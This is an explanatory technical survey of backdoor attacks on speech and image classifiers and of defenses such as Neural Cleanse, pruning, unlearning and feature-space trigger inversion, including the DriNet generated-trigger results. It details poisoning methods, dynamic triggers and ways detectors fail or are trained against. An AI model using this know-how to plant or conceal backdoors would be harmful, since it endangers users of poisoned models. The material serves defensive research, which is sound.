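# Neural Cleanse and Other Backdoor Defenses Tested on Dynamic Audio Triggers

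## Backdoors in speech models and the kinds of audio trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a certain feature, called the trigger, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. On all other inputs, it works as its owner expects. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers, including one that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when they had a particular sticker on them. Researchers developed most defenses for image models like these. Neural Cleanse (2019), an early and much-tested example, searches a trained model for signs of a trigger.

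Speech models are vulnerable to the same attack, but their triggers can be much less uniform than a sticker. The trigger can be a filter that alters each sentence differently, or a sad tone of voice. The attacker needs a way to interfere with training, and often has one, because developers train on recordings from the web or from volunteers, hire outside services to do the training, or start from a model that someone else has published.

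### One poisoned command

Suppose a company wants a model that recognizes ten spoken commands, including "stop" and "go". *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a public dataset the company could use, with 105,829 clips of 2,618 people saying one of 35 words. Each clip lasts a second or less, and 38,546 of them contain one of ten common command words. An attacker who can tamper with 1% of these 38,546 clips (the poisoning rate), or about 385, picks recordings of words other than "go", adds the same quiet tone to each, and changes their labels to "go" (the target label).

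Training adjusts the model's parameters until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. For the untouched clips, this means learning the words. For the 385 altered clips the word is no help, because "stop", "left" and "yes" all now carry the label "go". What these clips have in common is the tone, so the model learns a second rule: tone means "go". The survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, writes the whole process as the minimization of one sum,

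L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y′),

averaged over the training set. Here f is the model, L measures how wrong an answer is, x is a clean clip with its true label y, and x′ is a clip with the trigger and the target label y′. A large network can make both terms small at once. It then labels a clean "stop" as "stop", and the same recording with the tone as "go".

The company now tests the model on recordings it kept out of training. None of them contains the tone, so the second rule never applies and the model scores well. In Gu and colleagues' account of the attack, the user relies on this check and accepts any model that reaches a target accuracy on held-out data, even if it has a backdoor. By contrast, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that poisoning meant to ruin a model's overall performance usually shows up in the standard metrics, because it causes a large drop.

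A backdoor can have little effect on a model's accuracy on clean recordings. *STEP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reproduced seven published audio attacks, poisoning 20% of the training recordings. On average, the triggers worked 98.56% of the time, while accuracy on clean recordings fell by 0.67 percentage points, a drop few developers would notice. Very heavy poisoning can still reveal an attack. In one test in *DriNet* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the accuracy of a model for spoken digits fell from 92.7% to 78.2% as the poisoning rate rose from 3% to 50%.

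### Signals and tasks

A waveform is a list of air pressure measurements taken by a microphone, commonly 16,000 per second for speech. A spectrogram is a picture computed from the waveform, with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and brightness showing the strength of each frequency at each moment. Phase is how far the wave at a given frequency has moved through its cycle at a given instant. An ordinary spectrogram leaves phase out, so two recordings can look and sound nearly alike and still differ in phase.

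Some speech models take features derived from the spectrogram and others take the raw waveform. The difference matters for defenses borrowed from image research, because a spectrogram can be treated as an image. *Speech Recognition* (2018), a project on spoken commands, used spectrograms shrunk to 28 by 28 gray pixels. A defense that searches for a suspicious patch of pixels can be applied to such an image directly, but it is much less obvious where to search in a raw waveform of 16,000 pressure readings.

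The backdoor tests mostly concern three tasks. Spoken-command recognition, or keyword spotting, picks one word from a short list. Speaker identification picks the speaker from a set of known people. These experiments usually use its closed-set form, which assumes that the speaker is always in that set. Speaker verification checks whether a speaker is who they claim to be, and either accepts or rejects them. A backdoor makes a command model report a different word from the one spoken, and makes an identification model name a person the attacker chose. It can also make a verification model accept an impostor.

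### What varies from one recording to the next

The tone in the example is the simplest case because nothing about it varies. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) uses fixed clicks in the same way, each matched to a different target speaker. In some of its experiments, though, the loudness varied, with the click's energy set at random between about half and about twice that of the speech.

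A trigger can also keep the same sound but appear at different positions in the recording. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *FlowMur* that an attacker who plays a sound near a live speaker cannot know when that person will start talking, so a trigger that works only at a fixed point is of little use. They varied the trigger's position when preparing the attack so that the model would learn it at any position. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) also requires the trigger to work at any offset and on top of any recording.

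Sometimes the trigger pattern itself changes. Ye and colleagues trained a second neural network to generate triggers, so a defender has no single sound to look for.

With a shared transformation, the attacker puts every recording through the same operation instead of adding a separate sound. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter that shifts the phase of each frequency and ideally leaves its strength unchanged. The filter applies the same shift every time, but adds it to the phase of the original speech, which differs from sentence to sentence, so no two triggered recordings need share a phase pattern. Researchers have also used electric-guitar effects and changes of speaking speed as triggers.

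Finally, the trigger may be a property of the speech that a listener could name. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Conti and colleagues (2024) used emotional prosody, the changes of pitch, loudness, pace and pausing that make a voice sound sad or angry. They took recordings of actors speaking with the chosen emotion and changed only the labels, so "altering" a training recording can mean changing its label without editing the audio. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) used one person's natural voice as the trigger, so the backdoor activates when that person speaks, even if the attacker is absent.

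These groups overlap, and other papers divide triggers differently. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) has only two classes, perturbations added to the speech and changes to components of it such as pitch, timbre and prosody. Wang and colleagues distinguish additive triggers from transformations and from semantic changes like emotion. Both schemes classify triggers by how the attacker makes them. For judging a defense, it is more useful to classify them by what stays constant across triggered recordings, because that is all a defender has to find. An added sound stays the same even when its position changes. With a filter, only the operation is constant, and recordings that use sadness as the trigger may share only a loose resemblance.

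Papers on backdoors use the word "dynamic" in different ways. In image research, *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020) contrasts dynamic triggers with "static" ones, which have a fixed pattern in a fixed location. Lan and colleagues use the word only for triggers whose position varies. They put guitar effects and converted voices in a separate class, "audio-specific" attacks, in which each recording has its own trigger. Ye and colleagues call their generated patterns dynamic, and Schoof and colleagues apply the word to emotion. A statement that a defense "fails on dynamic triggers" can therefore mean several different things.

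In the broad sense, a dynamic trigger is one whose pattern, position or resulting waveform differs between inputs, while a static trigger has the same pattern in the same place every time. A sample-specific trigger is a dynamic trigger that the attacker computes from the recording that will carry it, for example by converting the speaker's voice.

### Where a defense can act

A defender can intervene before training, after it, or while the model is in use. The options depend largely on what the defender is allowed to see.

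| Family of defense | What the defender does | Access the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Screening training data | Looks for recordings that stand apart from the rest and removes them | The training recordings and labels, and often a model trained on them |
| Inspecting the trained model | Looks for traces of a backdoor, for example by trigger inversion, the search for a small input change that sends every input to one label | Usually the model's parameters and some clean recordings |
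| Repairing the model | Removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor, or trains the model further on clean data | The parameters, the right to change them, and clean recordings |
| Checking inputs at run time | Tests each incoming recording for a trigger | The model in use: its internal activations, its output probabilities or only its answers, depending on the method |

A company that trains its own model can try every method in the table, but a customer who sends recordings to a commercial service and gets back only a single label is limited to methods that check inputs using that label alone. Wang and colleagues call this the black-box, hard-label setting and consider it standard for commercial services.

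Defenders face a second difficulty besides access. NIST observes that most existing defenses target image classifiers and triggers with a fixed pattern. It adds that newer triggers, which depend on the meaning of the input or change with it, would also challenge trigger reconstruction and model inspection. Nearly every dynamic audio trigger described above fits that description in some way. NIST's warning is a prediction, though, and only tests on speech models can show how far it holds.

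### How researchers keep score

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that get the target label. If a researcher adds the tone to 200 recordings of words other than "go" and the model labels 190 of them "go", the rate is 95%. Recordings of "go" have to stay out of the count because the model would label them "go" anyway. Benign accuracy is the share of inputs without a trigger that the model labels correctly. If it labels 930 of 1,000 clean recordings correctly, its benign accuracy is 93%.

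Detectors that check inputs need other measures, because they typically give each recording a suspicion score and someone must choose the threshold for flagging it. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random triggered recording scores higher than a random clean one. If two triggered recordings score 0.9 and 0.5, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the triggered recording scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A value far below 50% means that the detector tends to give clean recordings higher suspicion scores than triggered ones.

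The equal error rate is measured at the score threshold where the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate. A detector that misses 8 of 100 triggered recordings and wrongly flags 80 of 1,000 clean ones at that threshold has an equal error rate of 8%. This figure can make the detector sound better than it is, because triggered inputs are likely to be rare in real use. If 10 of 10,000 recordings were triggered, the same detector would catch about nine of them and block about 800 clean ones.

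A defense that changes the model should be judged on both attack success rate and benign accuracy. A model that answers "stop" to everything has an attack success rate of zero for the target "go", but it is right only about one time in ten. Suppose that a backdoored model starts with 93% benign accuracy and a 97% attack success rate. A repair that leaves it at 91% and 4% has worked. A repair that leaves it at 40% and 4% has broken the model along with the backdoor. One that leaves it at 93% and 96% has barely affected the backdoor, but the owner could not tell this from accuracy alone. Pruning, which removes neurons, involves a trade-off between the two measures. Schoof and colleagues note that removing more neurons may disrupt the backdoor more, but risks losing neurons that the model needs for clean speech.

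The number of classes also affects how to interpret the attack success rate that remains after a defense. A model guessing at random among ten words will output the target label about 10% of the time, while one guessing among 251 speakers will do so about 0.4% of the time. A remaining rate of 10% may therefore be due to chance in a command model, but to a backdoor that still works in a speaker model.

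In practice, defenders are worse off than these examples suggest because they don't know the trigger. Measuring the attack success rate requires recordings that contain the trigger, which researchers can make because they planted it themselves. A company with a suspect model can measure benign accuracy before and after a repair, but it cannot directly measure whether the repair removed the backdoor.

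## How Neural Cleanse works and what it assumes

Neural Cleanse inspects a finished model before anyone uses it. The defender needs the model's parameters and some correctly labeled clean inputs, but doesn't need the training data or any idea of what the trigger looks like. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), reasoned that making a clean command model answer "go" to every recording should take a large change to the audio, because the change has to drown out whatever word the person spoke. If the model has a backdoor for "go", a small change is enough, because the trigger is itself a small change. A defender can therefore look for a label that takes an unusually small change to reach.

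### One search per label

The method was designed for images, and it describes a change to an image as

x′ = (1 − m)x + m·Δ.

Here x is the clean image, Δ (the pattern) is a set of replacement colors for the whole image, and m (the mask) holds a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel. A pixel keeps its original color where m is 0, takes the pattern's color where m is 1, and becomes a blend of 70% original and 30% pattern where m is 0.3. For a sticker on a stop sign, m is 1 where the sticker is and 0 elsewhere. Because m can also take values between 0 and 1, a computer can improve the mask in small steps.

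The defender picks a label t and searches for the mask and pattern that minimize

L(f(x′), t) + λ|m|,

averaged over the clean images. As before, f is the model and L measures how wrong an answer is, so the first term is small when the model answers t. In the second term, |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its values. For a mask of zeros and ones, that is the number of replaced pixels. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a picture of t over every image, which would work on a clean model too. The weight λ balances the two terms, and the program adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with the label t.

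The same mask and pattern must work for all the images. This requirement separates trigger inversion from the search for adversarial examples, which are small changes that fool a model on one particular input. Attackers can find adversarial examples even in models that have no backdoor.

The defender repeats the search for every label and records the recovered size |m| each time. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, Wang, Yao and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and they estimated that fully analyzing their largest models would take up to 17 days. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping all the searches early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 others chosen at random.

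### The anomaly index

The last step is to decide whether the smallest recovered trigger is suspiciously small. Suppose a command model has ten labels. The searches for nine of them give trigger sizes of 40, 42, 43, 44, 45, 46, 47, 48 and 50, and the search for "go" gives 12.

The median of the ten sizes is 44.5. Their distances from it, in increasing order, are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 32.5. The median of these distances, 2.5, is the median absolute deviation, which measures how spread out the sizes are. Multiplying it by a constant, 1.4826, gives about 3.71. The anomaly index of "go" is its distance from the median divided by this number, which is 32.5 / 3.71, or about 8.8. Neural Cleanse flags any label with an index above 2 and a size below the median, so it flags "go".

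If the tenth size is 39 instead of 12, the median and the spread stay the same, but the index falls to 5.5 / 3.71, or about 1.5, and the model passes. The cutoff size in this example is about 37.

The method uses medians because one extreme value hardly changes them. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the 12 would inflate the spread and score below 3. For values that follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the median absolute deviation times 1.4826 equals the standard deviation, so an index of 2 corresponds to two standard deviations. Wang, Yao and colleagues take this to mean a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier.

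The index depends on how tightly the other sizes cluster, so a high value does not always mean that a label is easy to reach. If nine labels had sizes of 44, 45 and 46 (three of each) and the tenth had 40, the tenth's index would be about 3.4, which would trigger an alarm even though its size is only 11% below the median.

### Results on images

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored image models. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square in the bottom right corner that covered roughly 1% of the image. The other two came from an earlier method, Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. All six scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2.

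| Model | Labels | Size of real trigger | Size of recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 |
| PubFig faces | 65 | 576 | 171.1 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 |

For the four poisoned models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same corner as the real one and looked roughly like it. For the two Trojan models, it appeared elsewhere, looked different and was about 11 and 6 times smaller than the real one, but it still made the models assign the target label to nearly every image. These models had evidently learned a broader rule than the attacker intended, and the search found the smallest trigger that satisfied it.

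Neural Cleanse also raised false alarms. In the backdoored YouTube Face model, it flagged the target label and 23 labels that had no backdoor. Some false alarms are unsurprising with 1,283 labels, because the 95% applies to one label at a time. If the trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them, or 29 labels, would lie more than two standard deviations below the center. Real sizes need not follow that distribution, though, and the method flagged no labels in the clean YouTube Face model.

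Later work found false alarms in clean models too. In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian, Suya and colleagues (2021) trained ten clean traffic-sign models with MobileNet, a compact network, and a threshold of 2 flagged six of them. The threshold was wrong for these models, but the index still tended to be higher for ordinary backdoored models than for clean ones. The AUROC (here, the chance that a random backdoored model has a higher index than a random clean one) was 84% for MobileNet and 100% for another network, ResNet-18.

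Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, had worse results with larger networks. They trained one clean and one backdoored model for each of eight combinations of network and dataset, with a small fixed patch as the trigger. Neural Cleanse judged both models correctly in only one combination, flagged both in two, and passed both in the other five. Qiu and colleagues suggest that depth is the problem, but Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, used Neural Cleanse to catch 18 of 20 patch backdoors in a 121-layer network, and had no false alarms on 60 clean models of three types. The false-alarm rate at a threshold of 2 therefore varies a lot between kinds of model. A careful defender would set the threshold using clean models of the same kind, but someone who downloads a model because they can't train one won't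 have those.

### Filtering, pruning and unlearning

A recovered trigger is also useful for repairs, and Wang, Yao and colleagues tried three.

The first filters inputs. The defender finds the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer whose activity rises most when an image carries the recovered trigger, and rejects any input that strongly activates them. When set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered images in the four poisoned models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models.

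Pruning switches off such neurons. In the traffic-sign model, removing 30% of the neurons in that layer cut the attack success rate to almost zero and lowered benign accuracy by about five points. In the YouTube Face model, the layer had only 160 neurons, and many of them also served normal recognition, so benign accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning an earlier layer worked much better. It reduced attack success to below 1% in all four poisoned models and lowered accuracy by less than a point.

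Pruning can look more effective than it is, as it did on the Trojan Square model. After 30% of the neurons were removed, the recovered trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender, who can test only with the recovered trigger, would have concluded that the repair had nearly succeeded.

The third remedy, unlearning, is further training in which some images carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore it. One pass over a tenth of the training data, with the trigger on a fifth of those images, was usually enough. The real trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six models, and benign accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Similar training on clean images alone left the success rate between 93% and 96% in the four poisoned models, so the drop in those models came from including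 the recovered trigger. In the two Trojan models, clean images alone lowered the success rate to 10.9% and 0%.

### When the target label stands out

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger it recovers for the target label is much smaller than those it recovers for the other labels. This assumption can fail even with a static trigger.

Neural Cleanse can miss a trigger that is too large. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the square trigger on the traffic signs, the method stopped detecting it beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit depends on how much an image must change for the model to assign it one of the other labels. In the YouTube Face model, the method could still detect triggers that covered 39% of the image.

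The outlier test can fail when too many labels are targets. If six of the ten commands in the example had their own backdoors, the median trigger size would be small, and none of the six would stand out. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were targets, although the searches still recovered the right triggers. Neural Cleanse also cannot detect all-to-all attacks, in which the trigger changes each label to a different one, for example by moving every digit up by one. According to *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), this is because no single pattern leads to any one label.

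The backdoor may also work on only some inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that trigger reconstruction assumes the trigger works on inputs from any class. An attacker could make one that turns "stop" into "go" but has no effect on "left" or "yes". The search would then have to find another way to change "left" and "yes", and the mask would grow. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest searching each pair of original and target labels separately, which worked in one test on digits but multiplies the computation by the number of labels. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes a similar weakness when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. Neural Cleanse flagged the target of a high-ASR backdoor as a clear outlier, but it could not tell models with a lower-ASR backdoor from clean ones.

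### Why two labels are too few

An outlier test also needs enough labels to show what is normal. With two labels it cannot work at all, as Qiu and colleagues proved. Call the two recovered sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. Their median is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both sizes lie (b − a)/2 from it, so the median absolute deviation is also (b − a)/2. The index is therefore

[(b − a)/2] / [1.4826 × (b − a)/2] = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67.

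When a model has only two classes, the sizes of the reversed triggers cancel out of the anomaly index. The index is 0.67 for sizes of 12 and 45, and also for sizes of 44 and 45, which is far below the threshold of 2.

The index can be computed with only three labels, but the result is fragile because it depends heavily on how close the sizes for the two clean labels are. Sizes of 12, 44 and 45 give an index of about 22. If the middle size is 35 instead of 44, the index drops to about 1.6 and Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor.

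This matters for speaker verification, where a model that outputs only "accept" or "reject" has two labels. Neural Cleanse would pass such a model however obvious the backdoor was. Comparing the two trigger sizes directly would prove little, because even a clean model could have very unequal sizes. It is probably easier to make a verifier reject everyone, by adding noise, than to make it accept everyone. Developers often build verification systems on a network first trained to tell many speakers apart. If the defender has that network with its original speaker labels, they can run the search on those labels instead.

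### What the mask means for sound

Wang, Yao and colleagues thought their basic idea would carry over to other kinds of data, but they called this the main open question. Each new kind of data would need a new formula for how a trigger changes the input and a new measure of how vulnerable each label is.

For a waveform, the obvious choice is one mask value per pressure reading, or 16,000 values for a one-second clip. A loud click that replaces a twentieth of a second of the recording then gives the mask an L1 norm of 800. A soft tone that lasts the whole second and makes up 10% of the signal has a mask value of 0.1 everywhere, which gives an L1 norm of 1,600. The tone's L1 norm is twice as large, even though the tone may be much harder to hear. The L1 norm measures how much of the signal the trigger replaces, which is a reasonable guide to visibility in an image but a poor guide to audibility.

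On a spectrogram, the mask has one value for each cell, meaning one frequency at one moment. A steady tone is now compact, filling about one row (28 of 784 cells) in the 28-by-28 spectrograms described earlier. A click would fill about one column. The same trigger can thus be large in one representation and small in the other, and the defender has to choose a representation without knowing the trigger. The mask in Neural Cleanse marks what to overwrite, while the mask in *SpeechGuard* (2026), a defense that cleans incoming recordings, marks what to keep. The *SpeechGuard* mask is ideally 1 for cells that contain speech and 0 for the rest, including the trigger, so multiplying by it leaves only the speech.

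Neural Cleanse can work on audio when the trigger is static. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* includes a test on models that recognize ten spoken commands, with 256 clean models and 256 backdoored ones for each of two kinds of trigger. One kind replaced between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds of the clip with a fixed pattern, and the other blended a faint pattern into the whole clip. Neural Cleanse had an AUROC of 91.2% for the first and 96.7% for the second. On small color photographs in the same study, its AUROC was only 53.7% and 57.2%, barely better than guessing.

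### Triggers that move or transform

The mask's fixed position may not matter much for detecting a trigger that can appear anywhere in a recording, even though such a trigger doesn't seem to fit the formula. If the model has learned to respond to a sound at any moment, adding that sound at one fixed moment also works on every recording, and the search can find it there.

Repair is harder, because one run of detection and unlearning may not remove every trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues backdoored a traffic-sign model with nine triggers, which were identical squares in different positions with the same target label. One run removed only one of the nine, and it took three rounds to bring the attack success rate of each below 5%. A sound that works at any of thousands of positions could need more rounds, unless unlearning it at one position also weakens it at nearby ones.

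Triggers that transform the recording are a more serious problem. As a toy example, suppose the trigger flips the waveform upside down, so that every reading x becomes −x. The operation is the same for every recording, but it changes each reading by −2x, which depends on the recording. To produce −x with the mask formula, the pattern Δ would have to equal −x wherever m is 1, so each recording would need its own pattern, but Neural Cleanse allows only one pattern for all recordings. Guitar effects, voice conversion and phase filters cause the same problem.

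### Finding a different shortcut

Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor without recovering the attacker's trigger. It only needs to find some small change that sends every input to the target label, and such a change may exist in a backdoored model even if the attacker never used it. In the Trojan models, for example, the recovered triggers looked nothing like the real ones but still worked. A speech model that has learned to react to a filter might similarly react to a short burst of noise that activates the same neurons.

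Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, give some support to this idea. They argue that a backdoor creates a region in the model's internal features (the numbers its layers compute from an input) that many different inputs can reach. They tested image models with four kinds of backdoor, making small changes to clean images that pushed the features in the same direction as the real trigger. The models assigned the target label to between 63% and 100% of the changed images, depending on the model and the attack. They conclude that a defender does not need to find the exact trigger.

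Neural Cleanse requires a single change that works on all images, but they computed a separate change for each image and left the search for a single one to future work. They also used the real trigger to find the right direction, which a defender could not do.

They also found that training a model to ignore the real trigger, known as unlearning, mostly stopped that trigger from working, but other changes to the input often still activated the backdoor. The same happened with two other repair methods on one dataset of small photographs. The original trigger's success rate fell to between 7% and 21%, but new changes still produced the target label 63% to 87% of the time. If models really do have many shortcuts to the target label, backdoors are easier to detect, but removing one shortcut is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

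### Searching internal features

Newer methods search the model's internal features instead of the input. The reasoning is that two triggered recordings may have little in common as sound, but the model gives both the same wrong answer, so their internal features must become similar somewhere in the network.

FeatureRE looks for a trigger among these features because triggered and clean inputs tend to separate there. Unicorn searches several spaces, including the input and the features, by learning a transformation between them. BTI-DBF first identifies which features the model needs for correct answers, then trains a generator to make inputs that keep those features and change the rest. Tabor still searches only the input, but adds penalties to the Neural Cleanse loss to discourage recovered triggers that are too large or scattered.

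BAN, the method of Xu and colleagues, first makes small changes to the model's parameters, chosen to cause as many errors on clean images as possible. In a clean model, these errors spread over many labels, but in a backdoored one they tend to concentrate on the target label. Next, BAN separates the features, as BTI-DBF does, by learning a mask over the outputs of the second-to-last layer, so that the features inside the mask give correct answers and those outside it give wrong ones. Finally, it runs the altered model using only the features outside the mask, which strengthens any concentration of errors, and checks whether one label dominates. BAN doesn't need a separate search for each label, which makes it faster.

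Xu and colleagues compared these methods on small color photographs in ten classes. They trained 20 models for each attack on each of three networks, so every figure below is out of 60. The BTI-DBF column shows results for a version they had corrected.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | Unicorn | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Fixed image blended over the whole picture | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
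| Slight warping of the picture | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Reduced color detail | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Separate pattern for each picture | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| None (false alarms) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The Neural Cleanse column tests the reply about shortcuts. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gives blending and warping as examples of triggers that Neural Cleanse can miss because they are spread over the whole input. Here it caught 59 of the 60 blended triggers, which cover the whole picture but are the same every time. It did much worse when the change differed from picture to picture. Slightly more than half of the warping models had a small universal shortcut to find, and the method never found one in the models with a separate pattern for each picture. The reply is therefore right for only some transformations, and a defender can't tell in advance which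 ones.

The feature-based methods did better on the triggers that vary, but most did worse on the plain patch, and three of them raised false alarms on clean models. Xu and colleagues think this is because a simple patch has a weaker effect on the internal features, while these methods look for strong effects. BTI-DBF in its original form detected only 5 of 20 patch backdoors and none of 20 blended ones on the one network where they tested it.

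These methods could in principle work on speech models, since internal features are lists of numbers whether the input is a picture or a recording. However, Xu and colleagues tested them only on images, and no published work appears to test any of the four on speech.

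## Neural Cleanse against machine-generated triggers in the DriNet study

In *DriNet*, an early test of Neural Cleanse on audio triggers that vary, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to produce the triggers. Neural Cleanse failed to detect the resulting backdoors. Image researchers had already reported a similar result, and their experiments, which covered more defenses, help interpret the audio result.

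### Generated triggers on images

In *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Wen and colleagues built three attacks on image classifiers. All three used small square patches that differed from image to image and could appear in several places, usually four. In the simplest attack, the patches were random noise. In the second, a small neural network called a generator turned random numbers into patches. The researchers trained the generator together with the classifier, so it learned to make patches the classifier could easily recognize. The third attack also gave the generator the target label, so it could make different patches for different labels.

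The attacks worked almost every time on handwritten digits, faces and small color photographs, with little loss of accuracy. On the photographs, the backdoored models were about 92% accurate, compared with 92.4% for a clean model.

A machine-generated trigger can be almost static. On the digits, the patches from the second attack looked nearly identical because the training did not reward differences between them. They varied visibly only after Salem and colleagues added more randomness to the generator.

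They then tried five defenses.

| Defense | What it does | Result against the dynamic triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small change that leads to one label | Judged every model clean, on all three datasets |
| ABS | Excites neurons inside the model and checks whether any of them forces one label | Found no backdoor (photographs only) |
| MNTD | Trains a classifier on many clean and backdoored models, then uses it to judge a new model | Detected most of the backdoors until the attacker trained against it |
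| STRIP | Checks inputs at run time by mixing them with clean ones | Failed for some target labels |
| Februus | Paints over the part of the image that most influences the answer | Left attack success rates of 72% to 82% |

The paper's abstract describes all five defenses as bypassed, but the MNTD result is more mixed. Salem and colleagues trained 50 MNTD classifiers and had each one score the backdoored models. The average score fell from 67 for a static trigger to between 0.5 and 3 for the dynamic ones, but at the default threshold 98% of the classifiers still recognized the random patches as a backdoor. For the two attacks with generators, 74% and 98% of the classifiers did so. Detection fell to one classifier in 50 only when the researchers added a copy of MNTD to the third attack's training and penalized the model for scoring as suspicious.

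Februus gives the clearest comparison between static and dynamic triggers. It cut the success rate of a static trigger to 0.25%, but the dynamic triggers still worked at least 72% of the time. The reason isn't obvious, because Februus uses a technique called Grad-CAM to find the influential part of an image, and Grad-CAM highlighted the triggers when Salem and colleagues applied it to their own models.

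The Neural Cleanse result is the hardest to interpret because every label in these models was a target, and Neural Cleanse struggles with many targets even when the triggers are fixed. Salem and colleagues name both the changing triggers and the number of targets as likely causes. Testing models with a single target label could have separated the two causes. Salem and colleagues had trained such models, but they ran the defenses that inspect the model only on those with many targets.

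The DriNet study also tested ways to remove triggers without finding them first. One method, intended to remove the trigger, passed each image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. This stopped the attack on digits and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. On the photographs, the attack success rate fell by only 25%, and accuracy on clean images fell by 4.8%. Shrinking the photographs to half their width and height and enlarging them again reduced attack success further, to between 57% and 67%, but lowered accuracy by over 15%.

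### The same idea on spoken digits

Ye and colleagues used recordings of the ten spoken digits from AudioMNIST, which has 3,000 of each digit, and Speech Commands, which has 38,908 across all ten digits. They attacked a 1D CNN, which slides small filters along its input, and an x-vector network, a design from speaker recognition that condenses a recording of any length into one list of numbers. Their generator's layers were similar in size to those of the image version, and they also trained it together with the model under attack.

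On AudioMNIST, poisoning 0.5% of the training recordings with the largest of three trigger sizes made the attack work 86.4% of the time on the 1D CNN and 63.3% on the x-vector network. When 3% were poisoned, it worked at least 95.7% of the time for every network and trigger size.

Speech Commands was much harder to attack. Poisoning 3% of the recordings gave success rates from 10.5% to 52.2%, and the lowest is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The rate passed 80% for every network and trigger size only when half the training recordings carried a trigger. That share is feasible for an attacker who runs the training, but not for someone who slips a few recordings into a public collection.

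For the defense test, Ye and colleagues compared DriNet with BadNets, the standard attack with a fixed trigger.

| Attack | Network | AudioMNIST: benign accuracy / attack success | Speech Commands: benign accuracy / attack success | Flagged by Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1D CNN | 99.9% / 95.6% | 91.2% / 67.7% | Yes |
| BadNets | X-vector | 99.9% / 94.9% | 91.5% / 65.8% | Yes |
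| DriNet | 1D CNN | 99.9% / 98.4% | 90.6% / 62.9% | No |
| DriNet | X-vector | 99.9% / 94.5% | 92.0% / 70.5% | No |

The paper's table gives each attack a single Neural Cleanse mark for both networks and both datasets. A figure shows the anomaly index of the BadNets, DriNet and clean models alongside the detection threshold. The DriNet rates for Speech Commands match those in the paper's larger set of experiments for 10% poisoning and the largest trigger, so the comparison probably used those settings.

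Unlike the image models, the DriNet models had only one target label, so multiple targets cannot explain why Neural Cleanse missed them. This makes DriNet a cleaner test than the image models, though several explanations remain possible.

### Why did Neural Cleanse miss them?

Weakness alone does not explain why Neural Cleanse's results differed between DriNet and BadNets. *Low-ASR Backdoors* showed that weak backdoors are harder to detect, and a trigger that works 63% of the time is fairly weak. But Neural Cleanse flagged the BadNets models, which were just as weak. Averaged over the two networks, the attack success rate on Speech Commands was 66.8% for BadNets and 66.7% for DriNet. On AudioMNIST, both attacks worked about 95% of the time or more.

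Neural Cleanse can also miss large triggers, and Rah and Cho proposed a method to overcome this limitation. Ye and colleagues report that their largest trigger was 3 × 5, or 15 values, so trigger size also seems an unlikely explanation.

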